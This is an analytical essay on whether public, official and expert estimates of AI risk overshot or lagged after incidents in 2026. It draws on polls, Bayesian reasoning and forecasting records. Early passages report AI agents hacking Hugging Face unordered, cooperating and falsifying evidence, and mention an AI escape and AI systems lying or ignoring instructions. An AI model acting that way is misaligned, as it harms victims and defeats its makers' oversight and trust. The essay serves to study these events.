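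The two July disclosures come close to a natural experiment, because they described the same attack five days apart. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the first as one of the earliest documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) had already classed the attack as an AI incident. But all the outside press reports collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* date from after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's fame surely helped draw that coverage, but its post also contained new evidence. Until 21 July, the natural assumption was that criminals had used an AI system to attack Hugging Face, which would show little about whether AI systems act against their makers' wishes. Someone who was unconcerned by the first announcement and alarmed by the second may therefore have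 updated correctly both times.

Technical severity, meaning what an incident reveals about an AI system's abilities and behaviour, also explains some of the difference. OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown software flaws, whereas JadePuffer relied on old ones. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about what happened in July was new, but says in a footnote that the use of unknown flaws was, and that this may be why officials singled out OpenAI. By this measure, what happened in July was more severe than the Mexican breach, in which people chose the targets and wanted the data.

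Finally, earlier incidents may have prepared the reaction to the July hacking incident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that US regulators had already had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos. The release of Mythos had alarmed security officials and financial regulators, mainly because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

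If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, officials may not have ignored the earlier evidence. Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 5% and will act once it passes 25%. Three incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the estimate to 9.5%, then 17%, then 30%. The official would act only after the third, despite giving all three the same weight. An observer who saw only the actions would conclude that the official had ignored the first two.

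These explanations overlap too much to separate with only a handful of incidents. Nationality may matter too, since most of the officials and newspapers are American and the victims of the largest breach were Mexican. I would rank the absence of a human attacker first and OpenAI's prominence second, but this ranking is only my judgment from the record.

### Reasons to think July deserved more attention

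80,000 Hours argues that the attack on Hugging Face still hasn't had the attention it deserves, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained within days that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered, and they tried to falsify the evidence. The company responsible did not notice until after the victim had gone public. None of the earlier incidents combined these features.

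Many people also formed their opinions before the worst facts were known. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, as of 24 July, neither company had disclosed even the exact date of the attack. The number of agents, the falsified records and the warning signs from May came out over the following weeks, so anyone who formed a view in July and stopped reading was reacting to a milder account of the incident.

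The main argument for less alarm is that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and that a research model never meant for release did most of the damage. This limits what the attack shows about products such as ChatGPT. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, although Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The argument is less reassuring about AI companies' internal tests, where safeguards are often weaker and the models stronger.

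### How neglect and alarm can cancel out

If attention depends more on how an incident is presented than on how informative it is, ignoring a quiet incident is as much an error as overreacting to a loud one. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. They miss a quiet incident with a likelihood ratio of 2, then react to a loud one with a ratio of 1.5 as if its ratio were 3. The two errors cancel, and they end at 25%, the same estimate they would have reached by weighing both incidents correctly.

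Polling this person just before and after the loud incident would show clear overreaction, because their estimate should have risen only from 10% to 14%. Their final estimate is reasonable given both incidents, but only by luck. In a year with only quiet incidents, their estimate would end up too low.

People who never heard of the Mexican breach did not misapply Bayes' rule by failing to update on it. Officials and journalists whose job is to look for such incidents have less of an excuse. The Decoder reports that shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a report documenting dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

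### Measuring coverage and severity

Existing counts of press coverage are too crude to settle the question. The AI Incident Database, to which users and editors submit reports, lists 34 reports for the November campaign, 12 for Hugging Face, and two for the Mexican breach (*Incident 1430*, 2026). One of those two is by Gambit, and the database omits the articles in Live Science and Engadget. The gap between Hugging Face and the November campaign probably also reflects what people happened to submit.

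The Japanese version of the Hugging Face entry in the AI Incident Database gives its creation date as 22 July, one day after OpenAI's post. The entry for the Mythos escape has a higher number, so someone apparently added it later, more than three months after Anthropic described the escape. The July attack seems to have led people to revisit evidence they had overlooked. Part of any jump in worry that month may therefore have been a late reaction to earlier incidents. A survey could check this by asking people which incidents they had heard of and when.

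Automatic collection can instead count one incident several times. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news, and the same attack appears in separate entries for Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's admission (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026), the "Skynet Day" coverage and the German wiki. The "Skynet Day" entry dates the attack to 22 July, after both companies had disclosed it.

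A better study would count articles about each incident in a fixed set of news outlets over the same number of days. Specialists would rate each incident's severity from a plain summary without company names. They would score the harm done separately from what the incident revealed about AI behaviour, since the Mexican breach and the Hugging Face attack would rank differently on the two scores. If equally severe incidents received very different coverage depending on who announced them, that would be evidence that presentation matters. An experiment could test this more directly by writing up the same facts as a company's confession, a security firm's blog post or a paragraph in a long technical document, showing each version to randomly chosen readers, and comparing their estimates of the risk.

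Researchers also need a measure of incident frequency that doesn't rise just because people start looking. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes more than 300 reported cases of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions in July, nearly double the figure for June. AI systems may have behaved worse that month, or people may have become more likely to report incidents after the news from Hugging Face. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because it went looking, but it also said how many runs it had searched, which gives a rate of about one in 47,000. Changes in that rate would be much easier to interpret if companies checked a random sample of test runs every month, regardless of the news.

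## Did public estimates of AI risk overshoot after the 2026 incidents?

Polls of Americans show no large, lasting jump in concern about AI after the attack on Hugging Face. They can't rule out a brief one, because few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after the attack.

One poll series shows a small rise in negative views of AI in September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. According to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), this was the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March.

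The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The margin for a change between two polls is larger, because both contain error. If August's margin was also 3 points, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. A record high isn't strong evidence of a change either. If the pollsters asked every month from March to September and opinion never changed, September's reading would still have a one in seven chance of being the highest.

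The difference between the August and September polls can't measure the public's first reaction to the attack, because OpenAI had disclosed its role on 21 July, before either poll. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Major AI companies also called for slower development, and 69% of the people in the September poll had followed that news. If the rise of 3 points is real, these warnings are a more likely cause than the attack.

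### Opinion before July

Judging whether the attack changed public opinion requires knowing where opinion was already heading. The longest yearly series comes from the Pew Research Center, whose latest figures are in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports another yearly series, from a survey with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and YouGov (2026) have repeated their questions over shorter periods. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers only a few months, but its two rounds of interviews were mostly with the same people.

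| Answer | Earlier readings | Last reading listed before 21 July 2026 | Dates and sample of that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and Park) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% | 22–28 June; 3,488 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% | 4–11 May; 3,270 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% | 19–23 March; 1,397 |
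| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) | 46% | 31 March–2 April; 1,099; margin 3.8 points |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 45% | 31 March–2 April; 1,099; margin 3.8 points |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% | 16 June–19 July; 1,320; margin 3.5 points |

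The series show different trends. Pew's figure moved 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, and has barely moved since. Gallup's fell and then returned to its 2023 level, so its last two readings on their own look like a surge in concern. Quinnipiac's rose 11 points in under a year. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise may have come from people making up their minds for the first time. Annenberg's fell by less than its margin of error.

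The sharpest rises in the table came well before July 2026, and no single incident explains them. Worries about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. On the broader question of AI's increased use, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were worried in June, up from 68% in 2023.

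Opinions collected before an incident can look like reactions to it if they are published afterward. Gallup interviewed people in May, but Semafor reported the results on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, under a heading about Americans turning against AI. Pew published its June figures on 18 August. Sorting polls by publication date would show a burst of concern after the attack, although everyone in both surveys had answered before it.

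Many Americans had also expected something like the attack. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). An AI system that slips out of its makers' control should change those people's minds less than it changes the other third's.

### Before and after the attack

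Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gives the clearest comparison of opinion before and after July. It repeated a March question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%, compared with 55% in March, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. By the September release, the public had had two months to hear about the attack and several weeks to hear warnings from AI researchers and companies.

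If both samples were the size of the March one, the margin of error on the change would be at least 3.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2. This is decent evidence against a large, lasting rise in this opinion, but the question is a poor measure of concern about the danger the attack revealed. Someone could become much more afraid of rogue AI agents and still expect the chatbot on their phone to do them more good than harm.

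In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In April, 45% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Differences between the polls could explain this 28-point gap even if nobody changed their mind. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a lower bar than causing the end of the human race. YouGov's respondents could choose "not sure", and 18% did. Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, while YouGov surveys members of an online panel that anyone can join.

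Small differences in wording or sampling can affect poll results as much as the changes in opinion that polls are meant to detect. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The 4-point discrepancy is within the combined margin of error, and it is larger than the rise Reuters/Ipsos found in September.

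Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that selected people at random and left out panels that anyone can join, such as YouGov's. In one poll of such a panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. A stable bias of this kind would distort a single figure much more than a change over time, so YouGov's series is still useful for trends. Roser also found a negative majority under every wording, though the wording affected its size. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited", and without it most of them would have had to pick a side.

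The October polls show that concern remained high, but not whether it had risen and started to fade. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. A Pew Research Center (2026) report published in June had already found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the figures can't measure a change, but the majority view clearly existed before the attack. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The nearest Reuters/Ipsos figure, from three weeks earlier, was 39%, but about half of those polled were unsure or gave no answer.

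On 5 November, YouGov repeated its question about AI's effects on society in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). Any difference from its April survey, seven months earlier, would reflect the attack, the September warnings and everything else that happened in between.

### Separating one incident from other news

Researchers often estimate the effect of a sudden event with an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the readings before the event, extend it past the event, and see how far the later readings depart from it. As a formula:

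share = a + b × t + after × [c + d × (t − T)] + error

Here t is the date of the poll, T is the date of the event, and "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The earlier level and trend are described by a and b, the sudden jump is c, and the change in the trend afterwards is d. An overreaction that faded would give a positive c and a negative d. A slow reaction would give a c near zero and a positive d, though the same pattern could appear if people heard the news late.

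Separating a jump in opinion from an existing trend takes many polls. Suppose a researcher has four monthly polls from before the attack and four from after, each with a margin of error of 3 points. If opinion had no trend, comparing the two averages would measure the jump to within about 2 points. But the researcher doesn't know whether there was a trend, and has to estimate the trends before and after the attack from the same eight polls. This raises the margin of error for the jump to more than 4 points, so a 3-point effect would probably be indistinguishable from sampling error even with a poll every month.

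The September warnings make the problem worse because the formula needs a separate jump and trend for them, and a monthly series has about one reading between late July and early September. No statistical method can tell from a single reading whether a jump is fading or still building. The incident also kept producing news in August and September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* connected British opinion to "a series of warnings" in the same week. That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but a survey taken after a busy summer can't separate the effect of that week from the effects of earlier weeks.

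Quinnipiac had only two earlier readings of expected harm, too few to establish a trend, so the estimated effect depends almost entirely on the trend the researcher assumes. The measure had risen by about a point a month up to March 2026, and at that rate it would have reached 61% by the end of September. The 53% that Quinnipiac found is 8 points below that projection, so someone could argue that the attack and the warnings had made people calmer. If the rise had already ended by March, the shortfall is only 2 points and is probably due to chance.

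Annenberg came closest to avoiding the problem. When news breaks during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered just before and just after it. This greatly reduces the influence of slow trends, although people who answer early may differ from those who answer late. Annenberg interviewed 652 people from 16 to 28 June and another 668 from 7 to 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the second round of interviews had started a week later, it would have included people interviewed before and after the disclosure.

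The Annenberg survey is still a useful baseline because 1,241 people took part in both waves, which lets researchers measure individual changes. Among these people, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, so many people changed their answers even though the total hardly moved. Some had changed their minds, and others had probably answered carelessly. With a third wave of the same people, researchers could see who became more worried after July.

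Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and the rise was just as clear among those interviewed twice. Opinions about AI can therefore change quickly without a famous incident, and surveys of this size can detect the change. The data centre dispute is also another possible cause of any worsening of opinion about AI in the autumn. Reuters mentioned local concern about noise and other effects in its report on the September poll, ahead of the November elections.

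### The share of worried people and the size of the risk

Even perfect polling with these questions couldn't show whether people overreacted, because the polls count how many people choose a particular answer and don't record how likely anyone thinks the risk is.

A poll that asks whether AI is likely to cause human extinction doesn't measure how far people revised their estimates after an incident, because it registers only revisions that cross the line between unlikely and likely. If a thousand people all doubled their estimates from 5% to 10%, the poll would find no change, because 10% still isn't likely. If 300 of them had instead moved from 49% to 51%, the share who call extinction likely could rise by 30 points, even if nobody's estimate changed by more than two percentage points.

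Answers about concern are even further from probabilities. A person might reasonably be "very concerned" about a 2% chance of extinction, because the loss would be so large, and could still be "very concerned" at 10%. They would have no way to report the fivefold increase in their estimate on that scale.

### Belief without priority

Many Americans regard AI as a possible cause of extinction but don't treat it as an important political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so only about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely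 did name it.

"Don't care" may be too harsh. A list of two issues leaves out much that people care about, and voters might see no way to influence AI or think extinction is centuries away. Many people who call extinction likely may also be expressing unease without ever having settled on a probability. If so, an incident could change their answer without changing much of what they believe.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change fast. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but it was only a weak test of this idea because it harmed a company that most voters have never used and didn't change their own lives.

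The attack by OpenAI's agents was the news Americans heard most about in July, but it may also have been evidence for the danger that worried most of them less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. People directed the less publicised breach of Mexican government agencies, so it was closer to the majority's fear. Many people fear both, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

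Support for action was already so high that it had little room to grow. In YouGov's April survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. None of these September questions had been asked earlier with the same wording, so the results can't show whether the attack increased support. Repeating The Argument's question about important issues would be more revealing, because AI started at 6% and had plenty of room to rise.

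### A before-and-after study at Harvard

One small study asked the same people for probabilities before and after they received new information. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

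The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after an event of about an hour, but this overstates how much people's estimates changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median therefore rose by 20 points when the middle-ranked answer moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and 61% of people stayed in the same range.

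| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Better-informed people changed their estimates less, as Bayes' rule predicts, since they had already heard most of the evidence. The final estimates are harder to explain this way. Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, the people who knew least gave higher estimates than those who knew most. If the event had only taught newcomers what informed people already knew, the two groups should have ended up with similar estimates on average. The newcomers' higher estimates therefore hint at overreaction.

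This is only a hint, because the newcomers had mainly heard one speaker's case, while the better-informed people may have known counterarguments that nobody raised that evening. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even when answering anonymously. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the audience's starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates. The study had no comparison group and no later survey, so it can't show how much of the change lasted until the following week.

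A talk also differs from an incident because it presents arguments rather than news of an event. A better test would give a random half of a national sample an account of the Hugging Face attack and the other half an unrelated story, then ask both groups for probabilities immediately and a month later. Random assignment would remove the influence of trends and other news. The test would work best with people who had not yet heard of the attack, because those who had could not serve as a clean comparison. By the autumn, however, people who still hadn't heard of it would be an unusual group.

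### Overshoot, sluggishness or neither

The polls don't show an overshoot, which would require concern to rise after the attack and then fall back without reassuring news. The available comparisons show no clear rise. Quinnipiac's figure was slightly lower than in the spring, and the small increase in the Reuters/Ipsos series starts from a poll taken after the attack. Both polls would also be consistent with a spike in late July that had disappeared by the end of September. Reactions to disasters in other fields have sometimes faded as quickly. For example, train travel in Spain recovered about two months after the Madrid bombings.

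Underreaction is more plausible than overreaction but no better established. If the attack was strong evidence of danger, people's opinions should have changed more than they did. But many Americans already expected AI to escape human control, and the polls mostly measured general attitudes, which an attack on one company needn't affect. Some people may also have known too little about the attack to react. The September figure of 69% refers to news about companies calling for a slowdown, and doesn't measure how many people knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face without orders.

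On balance, the record shows neither overreaction nor underreaction in the public's overall attitude to AI, though there is more evidence against a large and lasting overshoot than against underreaction. Some individuals did change their estimates a great deal, like the Forum writer who came to see loss of control as the default path. A national average could hide thousands of such people among those who gave the attack no further thought.

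## Do experts and forecasters revise their AI estimates too slowly or too sharply?

Experts and professional forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Researchers don't yet know whether they also revise their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too slowly, or too sharply. Researchers can measure how far these estimates move because experts and forecasters state probabilities, unlike most people in opinion polls. Even a long run of revisions in one direction is often not a mistake.

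### Growing more worried with each new model

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how people tend to become much more worried about AI after trying a newly released model and finding it better than the last one. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they had expected a model about this good, they should have been nearly as worried beforehand.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will be frighteningly capable. From a distance, they put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages 18%. The model arrives, as capable as they expected, and after an afternoon with it they go to 50%. If they could have predicted this reaction, and would have trusted it, their estimate beforehand should have been

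0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

People who expect to raise their estimate later have reason to raise it now only if they trust their later judgment. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate before they board. On AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because he will have seen more by then.

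Carlsmith also gives a limit on how much more worried a rational person can expect to become. Let p be today's estimate and q the probability that it will ever double. Imagine that the person writes down their estimate the first time it reaches 2p, or their final estimate if it never does. By the martingale property, what they write down must average p. The cases in which the estimate doubled contribute at least q × 2p to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

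q × 2p ≤ p, so q ≤ 1/2

The same argument shows that the chance of an estimate ever reaching x times its current value is at most 1/x. Someone at 1% today should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. The person in the example broke this rule, because they were at 18% and had an 80% chance of encountering the model that would raise their estimate to 50%, when the rule allows at most 36%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

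In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, so he was predicting that he would look at machines more capable than any human and feel 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. By his own rule, he should have thought such a large change less than 50% likely. He decided that his first estimate had been too low, and that admitting this was better than defending it for the sake of consistency.

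### When steady change is reasonable

After correcting their estimate to 42%, the person waiting for the new model will probably still become more worried. There is an 80% chance that the model will be as capable as they fear, which would raise their estimate by 8 points to 50%, and a 20% chance that it won't be, which would lower their estimate by 32 points to 10%. The average change is zero because the fall, though less likely, is four times as large as the rise.

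If a catastrophe could happen at any time before a fixed date, the estimated risk should fall steadily as quiet years pass. If there is a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the total risk at the start is 21%. After ten quiet years, only 14 remain, and the estimate should be 13%. A forecaster whose estimate falls this way has made no mistake, because less of the dangerous period remains each year.

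This is a problem for Nordhaus's test, which treats repeated revisions in the same direction as a sign of underreaction. A rational person's revisions don't predict their later ones on average, but that average includes the rare case in which the catastrophe happens and the estimate rises to 100%. Nobody will be running the test after a catastrophe, so the revisions researchers can study will all be downwards, and a perfectly rational forecaster will seem to be underreacting.

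People who think a catastrophe is unlikely can also have good reason to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of passengers on a river boat. They think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, in which case they will know there is a waterfall and their estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that very advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. Their worry should rise a little as the technology approaches, then fall if it turns out to be harmless. If the passengers' estimate jumped from 8% to 50% when they saw no sign, the jump would need some other explanation.

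Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that steady change in a forecast is common even without a deadline, because people usually expect to know more later. In Lewis's example, someone in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning re-election as French president. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of the possible new estimates is still 60%. A record of such forecasts would often show a series of small rises.

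Lewis was replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that sensible people's beliefs should move like a random walk, while other people's crawl in predictable directions. Steady movement in one direction is still some evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly, because slow updaters show this pattern more often than rational forecasters do. If they showed it twice as often, seeing it would raise the probability that a forecaster is too slow from 50% to 67%.

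Lewis says that doing better than this requires a scored record across many questions. If forecasters update too slowly, their later forecasts on a question will not be extreme enough, even if their first ones were well calibrated. For example, the events they have gradually raised to 80% might happen 90% of the time. Lewis guesses that less able forecasters usually overreact to the latest news instead.

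Lewis also warns against treating people as good forecasters just because opinion has moved towards their views. In his example, a well-calibrated group gives 90% to each of ten events, a bolder person gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. The bolder person's estimate was closer to the outcome than the group's nine times out of ten, and the group probably moved towards it each time. But the bolder person's average squared error is larger, at 0.196 against 0.180, because their extra error on the tenth event outweighs their smaller errors on the other nine. Many people moved closer to Yudkowsky's view after the Hugging Face incident, but that alone doesn't show that his estimates are accurate.

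### Small weekly changes and large swings

*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that someone who learns a lot about AI each week could rationally change their estimate by a percentage point in most weeks. The arithmetic from Augenblick and Rabin's test supports this. If a rational person starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, the squares of their changes should add up to 0.09 on average. A one-point change adds only 0.0001, so weekly changes of this size would take about 17 years to reach that total. A swing from 10% to 20% and back adds 0.02, so four or five such swings would reach it.

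Many people who think about AI risk report larger swings than this. On some days Carlsmith, for example, can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, much of the movement in their stated estimates is noise, and an average of their answers over several days would be closer to what they believe.

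The same problem appears on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. One analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on many subjects checked whether a rise in the median forecast one day predicted another rise the next, as it would if forecasters updated too slowly. The median was more likely to fall back after a rise. The analyst attributed this to noise. When few people have answered a question, one careless forecast can shift the median until others correct it.

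The reversals were weaker on questions with more forecasts, and the busiest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1 between changes on consecutive days. A rise of 5 points would therefore be followed, on average, by a further rise of half a point. The analyst wasn't fully convinced that even this momentum was real. If it was, it may only reflect people returning to the site on different days.

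Individual forecasting records suggest that weaker forecasters often revise too slowly or too sharply. In a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions about world politics, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled ones tended either to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large revisions. By this standard, someone who ignored AI for three years and then tripled their risk estimate after one headline doesn't look like a good forecaster, although a large revision is right when the evidence is strong enough.

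### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities are the best place to look for real errors because many of them can already be checked. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. These included questions on four AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

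| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, because rapid AI progress makes all four more likely, so the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, which is still a bad miss. General caution about technology doesn't explain it, since the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen. For its 2024 cost per kilogram, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was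 $7.50.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, which makes the improvement smaller than it first appears.

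METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result close to those year-end forecasts, 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

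In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider range of predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took between six and 18. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

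Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were more accurate. Most forecasters had expected little change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd found that they were right. This is a reason to be careful when using forecasts of ability to predict harm, since AI can exceed every forecast on a test while the economy changes little.

### A forecast that is too low and a revision that is too small

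None of these misses shows by itself that anyone underreacted. Most of these people gave only one forecast per question, so they may just have started from a poor prior.

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, explains his own errors in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can now handle tasks one hour long, and that this length doubles every seven months at the old pace or every four months at the new one. In a year it will be 3.3 hours or 8 hours. Someone who thinks the two equally likely will forecast about 5.6 hours, which will be 30% too low if the faster pace continues. As results come in, they will rightly put more weight on the faster pace and raise their forecasts, but each new forecast will still be somewhat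 low. A regression of their errors on their revisions will therefore show underreaction. Farmer and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated forecasters of interest rates.

The example also shows why a long list of missed benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks: the misses may all come from one mistake. A forecaster who misjudges the pace of progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and task length all at once.

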